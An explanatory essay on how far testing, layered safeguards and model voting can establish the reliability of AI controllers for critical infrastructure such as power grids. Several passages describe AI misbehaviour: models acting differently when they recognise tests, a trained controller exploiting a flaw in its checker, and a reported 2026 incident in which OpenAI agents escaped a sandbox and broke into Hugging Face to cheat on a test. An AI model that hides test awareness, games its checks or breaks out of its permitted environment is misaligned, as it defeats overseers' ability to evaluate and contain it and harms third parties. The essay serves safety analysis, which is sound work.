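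Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how long a system is likely to keep working after a failure-free test. They also assumed a constant failure rate, but treated the rate as something about which an observer has beliefs and updates them as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts in "complete ignorance", which in their formula means that every failure rate is equally plausible, the probability that a system will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

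t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A controller that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. After ten years without a failure, it has a 91 percent chance of another such year, a 50 percent chance of another ten, and a 17 percent chance of another fifty. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failing.

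Other evidence adds only limited confidence. If a developer's method has produced a sufficiently reliable system ten times out of ten, the same kind of reasoning gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next system will be reliable enough. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such a record with a long failure-free test gives somewhat more confidence, but not dramatically more. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running, so testers are very unlikely to find any particular one of them.

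Neither paper shows that software this reliable is impossible to build. Littlewood and Strigini argue that if engineers did build it, they would not know until after a very great deal of use. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the main international standard for safety-related electronics, IEC 61508, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but also notes how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

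### Starting with more than ignorance

Assuming complete ignorance before a test is pessimistic, since nobody would connect a controller to a national grid without knowing anything about it. But starting with more confidence can make the test almost irrelevant. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of engineers who want to show that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours but can test it for only a thousand. They can reach that conclusion only if they already believed it before the test.

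Statisticians have since developed a compromise called conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers state only a limited belief that they can defend, and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) explains that the method is meant for safety-critical software with no recorded failures and too little data to justify detailed assumptions about the failure rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) works out worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure.

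For example, suppose engineers have checked the controller so thoroughly that they give it a 50 percent chance of having no faults at all. If it does have a fault, they claim nothing about how often it causes a failure, and call the unknown rate λ. After t₀ years without failure, the probability of another t years is

(0.5 + 0.5e^(−λ(t₀ + t))) / (0.5 + 0.5e^(−λt₀)).

After ten years without a failure, the chance of ten more is at least 83 percent whatever λ is, and the chance of fifty more is at least 65 percent, compared with 50 and 17 percent for the ignorant observer. The 65 percent minimum occurs when λ is about one failure every 22 years, which is rare enough to go unseen for a decade but still likely to produce a failure in the next fifty years.

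This is a real improvement, but most of it comes from the 50 percent figure, which the engineers had to justify without the test. They might be able to justify it for a short program with a formal proof. But "no faults" is hard even to define for a trained network that forecasts demand, because every forecast is slightly wrong.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper after two decades and found its basic message still valid. They said they would now emphasize confidence more, and noted that good engineering practice is evidence that a program has no faults, not evidence for any particular failure rate. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so the doubt is now whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also said they had never set a fixed numerical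 limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Meanwhile, requirements had become harder to meet. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was supposed to fail at most once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B 20 years earlier.

### Conditions that change after the test

All these calculations assume that the system in use is the one engineers tested and receives the same kinds of input. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a program's reliability varies considerably from one user to another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into one for another.

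Updates are a particular problem for AI systems. If a utility replaces its controller's model every two years, no version runs for more than about 17,500 hours, and the best limit that 3/T can give for any version is one failure every eight months. The utility can count the older versions' records only if it has reason to think that the new version is no worse. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes conservative methods that turn evidence of this kind into a reliability claim. Such evidence is harder to find when retraining a network, which may change millions of numbers at once, than when a programmer has changed one line that a colleague can examine.

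Inputs can also change because the system works well. Suppose the controller publishes electricity prices for the next hour, and after it has worked well for a few years, most households let their car chargers and heaters follow those prices automatically. A low price at midnight might then switch on a million chargers in the same second. Demand records from before this change contain no such surge, so a test based on them would have missed it, however long it ran.

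### Models that recognise tests

Language models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use, and if they behave better in tests, a good result may mean little. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, report figures from the UK's AI Security Institute on two of Anthropic's models. When the institute's researchers asked the models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of the tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5 percent. But the rate at which the models mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. Someone who only read what they wrote would have concluded that the newer model noticed tests less often. (The question may itself have made the models suspicious, so 45.5 percent is not necessarily how often Opus 4.6 noticed at the time.)

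Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models, one classifier per model. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the classifiers picked out the test more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This shows that the models' internal activity differs between the two kinds of prompt, but not that the difference affects their behavior.

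The evidence on whether models act on their awareness of being tested is mixed. In one experiment that Donnelly and colleagues cite, adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In another, strengthening models' awareness of tests changed their behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied from model to model. A 2026 study of open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, found that this awareness had at most small effects on their answers. Nobody knows how large the effect is for a new model, so testers cannot apply a standard correction, but these results do not show that safety tests are generally worthless.

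Donnelly and colleagues then tried to detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so. They trained a model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the sign § to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. It marked 99.7 percent of questions from a well-known multiple-choice exam, which are easy to recognize as a test, but only 5 percent of prompts from a collection of harmful requests, and none from a set of tests in which the model carries out harmful tasks with software tools. The researchers then tried to predict when the sign would appear using three families of methods for reading a model's internal state, including ten simple classifiers, but none was reliably better than chance. They regard this as an easy case because the model relied on obvious clues.

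A longer test does not help with this problem. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, a million failure-free hours of testing put a very tight limit on its failure rate in tests it can detect, but no limit on its failure rate elsewhere.

### Rare behaviour at a billion requests a day

Suppose a language model gives a dangerous answer once in 100 million requests. A safety test of a million requests has a 99 percent chance of missing it. If people send the model a billion requests daily, it gives the dangerous answer about ten times a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) states the general rule that the expected number of failures is the number of requests multiplied by the probability of failure. The rule treats requests as independent, so it is only a first approximation. Once a user posts a request that produces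 the dangerous answer online, thousands of others may copy it.

By the same reasoning as for 3/T, testers would need 300 million requests without a dangerous answer to show that the rate is at most one in 100 million. The public would send that many in about seven hours. If people can survive and correct a failure, the first day of use therefore provides more evidence about it than any affordable test, as long as somebody checks the answers.

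*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to learn more from a small test. A model's answers vary, so it may refuse a forbidden request 999 times and comply the thousandth time. A test that records one answer per request would almost certainly record a refusal. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, instead measure the probability that the model will comply with each request, which is 0.001 in this example. This shows how close each request came to working, even if none worked.

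They then forecast how risky the riskiest request will be among many more requests than they tested. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as record floods, suggests that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose the line implies that the top score rises by 0.5 with every tenfold increase in requests. If the riskiest of 1,000 requests works 1.5 percent of the time, the riskiest of 10,000 should work about 8 percent of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 21 percent.

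To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write large numbers of requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, not whether the whole answer was useful. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72 percent of forecasts for the riskiest request were that close, and 34 percent were too low. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different sets of instructions to test whether it would choose to seek power or avoid being switched off. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 0.05 on average.

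A tenfold error is acceptable when deciding which risks to investigate, but not when certifying that a failure is extremely improbable. The forecasts also covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the researchers had tested, and both sets of requests came from the same source.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the method can fail badly on real requests. They took user messages that had been marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

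The method fails when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks. Suppose one request in 5,000 is in a language that the safety training hardly covered. A sample of 250 will probably include none of these, and the line fitted to the other requests contains no information about them, so a better forecasting formula would not help. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by training it until its riskiest responses follow the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 and 60. Like choosing a controller that is easy to verify, this approach makes the system fit the available evidence. But it presumably cannot help with a kind of input that the training data also lacks.

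Others have tried to make rare failures more common in the test and then correct for the increase. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect harmful answers, and weight each one. If the altered model gives an answer one time in ten and the original would give it one time in 100,000, each occurrence counts as a ten-thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition.

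They also showed why one answer per request is not enough. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. It gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them when asked once, and at least one harmful answer to 74 percent when asked 10,000 times. Another program judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag about 63 percent of the requests even if every answer were harmless. Littlewood and Strigini foresaw this problem when they wrote about trust in the program that marks the answers.

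*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event in steps, for models whose internals are secret. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long answer, and one in ten of those produces an extremely long one, then the probability of an extremely long answer is one in a thousand. At each step, the method generates new prompts similar to the ones that got that far. It needed as few as 200 evaluations, and it worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But a mathematical formula generates the prompts, and Eshra and colleagues say their figures can be used to compare models, not to estimate how often people will see the behaviour.

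A few inputs often cause most of the failures. By concentrating on those inputs, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) measured very low error rates on arithmetic word problems with up to 156 times fewer runs than random sampling. In this task, anyone can check the answer and the range of questions is known in advance.

OpenAI researchers have tried to make testing more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that people had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. They tried this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, and for GPT-5.4 they made their predictions without knowing the outcome. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method predicted correctly 92 percent of the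 time whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Real conversations should also give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. However, the method cannot measure very rare events precisely, as Eshra and colleagues point out. The conversations also come from people using the old model, so they cannot show what people will attempt with a more capable one.

### Testing a controller that holds real power

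Testing works well for failures that are common enough to count. Suppose one version of the grid controller badly misjudges demand on 1 percent of simulated evenings and another does so on 2 percent. After 5,000 evenings each, testers would expect about 50 errors from the first and 100 from the second, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance. They can choose the better version, repeat the test after every update, and see whether the error rate is rising. The comparison is useful even if the simulator is somewhat unrealistic, as long as it does not favour one version.

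This approach cannot show that a blackout will happen less than once in 10,000 years. Testers can count the smaller errors that might lead to a blackout, such as bad forecasts, and extrapolate from them. But the extrapolation fails if the blackout has a different cause, just as the predictions for toxic messages failed when the sample was missing a rare kind of input.

Some failures may also depend on how much the controller runs. Arvan objects that nobody has tested language models with real control over infrastructure, and this matters even if the model does not plot against people. An ordinary controller could have a fault that matters only when it runs every region at once, because until then a neighbouring region can supply the missing electricity.

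Engineers can make tests more realistic in stages, for example by letting the controller run one region for several years, with staff ready to take over, and then adding a second region. This would reveal many faults while keeping the damage tolerable. But the staff would correct some errors before they grew, so the results would reflect the performance of both the controller and the staff. In the country where the engineers have retired, the controller's first test without them comes when it is already running the whole grid, and a failure then would cause a national blackout.

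## Layers of safeguards and failures that defeat several at once

To show by testing that a safeguard misses at most one bad command in a million, engineers would have to give it about 3 million bad commands without a single miss. To show that it misses at most one in a hundred, they need only about 300. If they put three of these weaker safeguards in a row, and each misses independently of the others, they can multiply the miss rates and get one in a million from fewer than a thousand tests.

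Defence in depth is the engineering term for using several safeguards against the same harm. American fire rules for nuclear power stations, for example, require operators to prevent fires, detect and put out any that start, and remain able to shut the reactor down safely.

### Three layers and one shared cause

Suppose the grid's AI controller issues a bad command. A checking program should reject it. If it doesn't, an operator watching the screens should cancel the command, and if the operator misses it too, relays should disconnect some customers before the whole grid fails. Suppose each layer fails on 1 bad command in 100. If the failures are independent, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail, all three fail on (1/100)^3 of bad commands, or one in a million.

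Now suppose that all three layers take their readings from the same sensors, and a faulty update makes the sensors report a normal frequency whatever the true one is. The checking program accepts the command, the operator sees nothing wrong, and the relays stay closed. This is a common-cause failure, one event that disables several safeguards at once. If p is the probability that a layer misses, and a share β of its misses come from a cause that disables all three, the probability that all three miss is

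βp + ((1 − β)p)^3.

With p at 1 in 100 and β at 5 percent, the first term is 0.0005 and the second is less than 0.000001. The layers together miss about 1 bad command in 2,000, roughly 500 times the rate of one in a million.

Adding more layers barely helps, because the shared cause defeats them all. Two layers would miss about 1 in 1,700, three about 1 in 2,000, and ten still about 1 in 2,000. Halving β, for example by giving the relays their own sensors, would help more than adding seven layers. To get close to one in a million with three layers, the engineers would have to reduce β to about 1 in 100,000.

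This calculation is the beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers have used since the 1970s. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*, a guide from a maker of reliability software, lists vibration, temperature, wrong calibration and poor maintenance among the typical shared causes. To find β, analysts collect records of similar pumps or valves failing together at many power stations, then apply the average share to the failure rate at one station. Joint failures are rare, so there are few records, and analysts disagree about how to use them. The 5 percent above is only an illustration, and nobody has comparable records for AI controllers and the programs that check them. The model is also crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every layer. Later models allow for causes that disable only some layers, such as two out of three.

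### Twenty-seven programs for one job

An engineer can find shared sensors and power supplies on a diagram, but programs can fail together even when they share no parts. In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, all the versions run at once, and the system follows the majority. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its flaps and slats, and disconnected the system if they disagreed. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its programs disagreed. Both systems could respond safely to a disagreement, but a power grid has no fail-safe state, so its operator would need at least three versions and a vote.

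The method should give very low failure rates if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write the same program from the same specification without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that they would not filter out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

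Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But on 1,255 of the million inputs, at least two programs failed together, and on two of those inputs, eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software-engineering blog, calculates from the original data that independent failures would have produced about 127 inputs with multiple failures.

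Programs written at different universities also failed on the same inputs, so attending the same university does not explain the shared failures. One program from Virginia failed on 2,297 inputs and one from California on 936. By chance they would have shared about two failures, but they shared 325. Some of the mistakes were easy to make. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. The student with the most experience of this kind of software made several mistakes that others also made.

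Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of inaccuracies. In the original paper, Knight and Leveson caution that the experiment covered only one short program and that voting may still make a system more reliable, though by less than the theory predicts. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the shared faults and found that small changes to the way the teams worked would probably not have helped much.

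One explanation Knight and Leveson suggest is that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody. This alone can make it wrong to multiply the layers' miss rates together. Suppose 1 bad command in 100 is hard to recognise, and each layer misses half of the hard ones and about 0.5 percent of the rest. Each layer still misses about 1 in 100 overall. But an eighth of the hard ones get past all three layers, which comes to about 1 bad command in 800, even though no sensor has failed and no layer affects another. On a grid, the hard cases would include weather that nobody has seen before.

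The shortcut therefore needs evidence that the layers are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot provide this evidence at very low failure rates, because gathering it would take the same long test that the engineers were trying to avoid.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

AI has made it cheap to write extra versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the original experiment forty years later, replacing the students with AI coding agents that used 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those ran on a million inputs without failing. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

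Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The programs had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, and many of them used the circle that passes through all three. When the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much too big. Programs written by different agents in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues also had every group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for three, which they call strong evidence that the method is useful. But one very bad program caused more than half of all the single-program failures, and two correct programs will always outvote it. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each, so voting improved on them much less. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, presumably because at least two of their programs had made the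 circle mistake.

A larger study supports the same conclusion. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and about a quarter when all the programs came from the same model. Going from three versions to five hardly changed that share. The programs' failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This makes voting less useful against remote failures, because extra versions would help least on unusual inputs.

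Models also share mistakes when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at pairs of models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. In data on 71 models, the pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. In data on 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 percent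 of questions.

These results matter for any plan to have one AI model check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If so, using one model to check another would become less reliable as models improve.

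Testing layers in pairs does not show how often they all fail together. Suppose two coins are tossed. Layer A fails if the first lands heads, layer B fails if the second lands heads, and layer C fails if the two match. Each layer fails half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, as they would if they were independent. Three independent layers would all fail an eighth of the time, but these all fail a quarter of the time, whenever both coins land heads. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a gap of this kind in data on 67 models. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, while the rate expected from how often the models failed in pairs was 2.1 to 2.3 percent. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 is a small number, but no vote among those models could have solved these problems.

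Choosing models that differ helps. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much 38 models differ by compressing their answers together, since two texts compress further if they share patterns. On a measure of joint failure that subtracts what chance would produce, the most different pairs scored about half as high as the most similar pairs. Even the most different pairs still failed together more often than chance predicts.

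A layer of a completely different kind is probably better still. A relay that measures the frequency of the current has no training data in common with a language model, and a small program backed by a proof can't contain a misconception learned from the internet. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers look for ways their parts could fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than just hoping the parts will differ. For the grid, that means checking every pair of layers for a shared sensor, power supply, supplier, maintenance crew or assumption about the weather.

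### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some systems will always contain connections that nobody has noticed and so nobody can remove. He developed the theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after a series of individually unremarkable problems led to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A valve there had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. A light on the control panel seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

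Perrow argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems that combine complex interaction with tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that one event follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to work out what is happening. He called the accidents "normal" because they arise from the nature of the system, not because they happen often. In his chart of technologies, power grids were tightly coupled but their interactions were fairly predictable. An AI controller could make those interactions less predictable, as AI tools did in RAND's simulations.

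On this view, extra layers can do harm. Each one adds parts that can interact. People also relax when they know another layer will catch their mistakes, and managers may use the added safety to run the system harder. Suppose the operator in the example trusts the checking program so much that he now misses 1 bad command in 10. The three layers together then miss 1 in 100,000, ten times as many as before, even if their misses are independent.

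Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers, many of them at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that some organisations run dangerous, complicated and fast systems for years with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company, and called them high-reliability organisations. Perrow had argued that no organisation could handle both tight coupling and complex interaction, because tight coupling requires strict central control and complex interaction requires people on the spot using their own judgement. The researchers found that aircraft carriers switch between the two. Officers give the orders in routine work, but even a junior sailor who sees a danger on the flight deck can stop a landing. Crews also train constantly and report small errors instead of hiding them.

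The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, and concluded that Perrow's fitted the evidence better. No weapon had ever gone off by accident, which seems to favour the optimists, but Sagan found a series of close calls, some of which the safety systems had helped to cause.

Both theories are hard to test. If a system has had no accident, a follower of Perrow can always say that it hasn't run for long enough. The research on high reliability relies on good safety records, which are weak evidence about very rare disasters. It does show that organisations can make the more common failures much rarer, but they did so with skilled people who practise all the time and can take over. A fully computer-controlled world would have few such people left.

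### When a system searches for the gap

In both Perrow's accidents and the students' mistakes, nobody was trying to make the safeguards fail. A miss rate of 1 in 100 applies to commands that arrive more or less at random. That rate can be badly wrong for a system that tries many ways to reach a goal and keeps the ones that work.

If a safe has three dials with 100 positions each, a random setting opens it one time in a million. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, a thief can find the positions one at a time, in at most 300 tries, even though the dials are independent. Layered safeguards have the same weakness if a system can learn which layer stopped it and try again.

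This can happen even if the system is not malicious. Suppose engineers train the grid controller to keep costs down and do not penalise it for rejected commands. Training will then favour low-cost commands that pass the checking program, including any that pass only because the program has a flaw. Even if only one in a billion random commands would trigger the flaw, the trained controller might issue such commands every day.

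The outcome then depends on how soon somebody notices. Suppose staff have a fixed chance of noticing each wrong try and stop the search permanently once they notice one. If the searcher never repeats a setting, the chance of getting through all three layers is as follows.

| Chance of noticing each wrong try | Chance of getting through all three layers |
|---|---|
| 0 | certain |
| 1 percent | about 1 in 4 |
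| 10 percent | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 percent | about 1 in 125,000 |
| 100 percent | 1 in a million |

The original figure of one in a million is correct only if the first wrong try ends the search. Alarms that people investigate promptly may therefore improve safety more than another layer would. But operators can stop a grid's controller at the first suspicious command only if something else can run the grid in the meantime, such as a simpler program or engineers who still know how.

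A search for gaps in the safeguards can also fail because there are none. A mechanical stop leaves no gap in what it covers, and neither does a proof whose assumptions hold. Where a gap does exist, the searcher may be too weak to find it, and until recently it was reasonable to assume that AI systems were.

### AI agents outside their limits in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, a test environment it believed was cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents got out of the sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that they were active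 there from 11 to 13 July and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. By OpenAI's account, the agents were looking for information to help them cheat on the test.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and from the internet, but both separations failed. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* cites figures from the research organisation METR showing that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. One internal software service that all the agents could reach contributed to both failures, making it a shared cause in the terms of the beta-factor model. Because the agents exchanged messages, a discovery by one was soon available to hundreds of others, so the search went much faster than 1,200 separate searches would have.

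The agents used the shared service so heavily that it broke down in early July. Security staff investigated and restricted the service, but they did not realise how much was going on, and the search continued. OpenAI has since admitted that early signs like this could have led it to respond sooner.

Other companies had similar cases. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The testers had wrongly assumed that the exercise was separated from the outside world. ITPro reports that Meta made a similar admission.

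People disagree about how much of this to blame on the AI. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, argues in WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026) that people chose to switch the safeguards off and that the system followed its instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, stresses that the agents carried out the attack almost entirely by themselves. Both can be right, because people removed some of the layers and the agents then found gaps in the rest. OpenAI at first treated the incident mainly as a security problem. Its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, updated in September, puts more weight on the models' tendency to resort to unacceptable methods when a task is hard.

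The technical report recommends that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack be "independent of one another". The guardrails on OpenAI's public products were not protecting Hugging Face in July, though the report claims, perhaps correctly, that they would have recognised the activity as unsafe. Engineers who switch off the relays to see what a new grid controller can do would be taking the same risk, unless they have checked that the test grid has no connection to the national grid.

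## What a failure costs when essential services run on computers

Suppose a thousand electricity companies each use a computer controller that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any year. If the companies use separate systems that fail independently, an average of one company fails each year. Two or three fail in some years, but the chance of ten failing in one year is about 1 in 10 million. If all the companies use the same system, and any fault in it stops every copy at once, the average is still one failure a year, but all thousand companies fail together about once in 1,000 years.

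The shared system does more damage, even though the average number of company failures per year is the same, because a company that fails alone can get help from the others. Suppose the country has 50 repair crews, and each crew takes a day to restore one company. With separate systems, nearly every failure lasts one day, so the yearly average is about one company-day without power. If all thousand companies fail together, the crews restore 50 a day, so the last companies wait 20 days and the average wait is 10.5 days. That adds up to 10,500 company-days once in a thousand years, or an average of 10.5 a year. Each day would also be worse than in a single-company failure, since no neighbouring town would have power, water or an open hospital.

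A single supplier can spend far more on testing than any of a thousand small developers, and when one company finds a bug, all of them get the fix. If these advantages made the shared controller more than about ten times as reliable as the separate systems, it would cause fewer company-days without power. People might still reject it, because they may not accept even a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a national blackout lasting weeks.

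### Outages from 2003 to 2025

No AI system is known to have blacked out a country, so the evidence about the consequences comes from failures of ordinary software and equipment. On 14 August 2003, a blackout affected up to 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, according to the Power System Outage Task Force's *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004). Parts of the United States had no power for four days. At FirstEnergy, the Ohio company where the trouble began, the alarm software failed shortly after 14:14. The inquiry's findings, quoted in eWeek's *Blackouts Begin at Home*, show that the operators did not know this. They therefore had no reason to distrust screens that showed no alarms. Electricity Forum's *Software bug contributed to blackout* quotes a company spokesman as saying that the bug had never appeared before that day and took weeks to find.

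The investigators put most of the blame on causes other than the bug. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) lists poor communications, inadequate training and trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too close to its lines. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the organisation responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, also traces the causes to people's decisions. The bug could still have mattered a great deal. Trees can bring down a few lines in any summer, but without alarms the operators missed the period when quick action might have limited the blackout's spread.

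The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike caused a much faster failure on 19 July 2024. Its program runs deep inside Windows and looks for signs of an attack. That morning the program received new detection rules that used 21 inputs, but it supplied only 20 (The Hacker News, 2024). When it tried to read the missing input, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had relied on tests from March, and it withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. More than 8.5 million computers crashed, according to Help Net Security's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage*. Television stations went off air and hospitals cancelled appointments.

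Withdrawing the update did not fix the crashed computers. Staff had to go to each machine, start it in a special mode and delete a file, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The biggest-ever global outage*. At ten minutes each, repairing 8.5 million machines would take 1.4 million hours. About 99 percent of the affected program's Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

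Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents computers and storage to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend, failed in Virginia. Amazon attributed the failure to a "latent race condition" (InfoQ, 2025), a hidden flaw in which the result depends on which of two processes acts first. Two automated processes were updating the database's entry in the internet's address directory, and the order in which they acted left the entry empty. The automation could not repair the entry, so engineers had to do it by hand, according to Amazon's summary (reproduced in Chiang, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia*). They restored the database in under three hours, but the services that depended on it took much longer to recover. *AWS Outage Analysis* (ThousandEyes, 2025) puts the whole disruption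 at over 15 hours and names Slack and Snapchat among the companies affected.

The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, Europe's association of grid operators, attributes the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 to several weaknesses that together let the voltage rise too quickly. Operators had just damped some oscillations on the grid, and the measures they used also raised the voltage. Many wind and solar plants were not set to respond to voltage, and some conventional power stations did less to control it than the rules required. Generators then began to disconnect, many to prevent damage from the high voltage. Some had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected.

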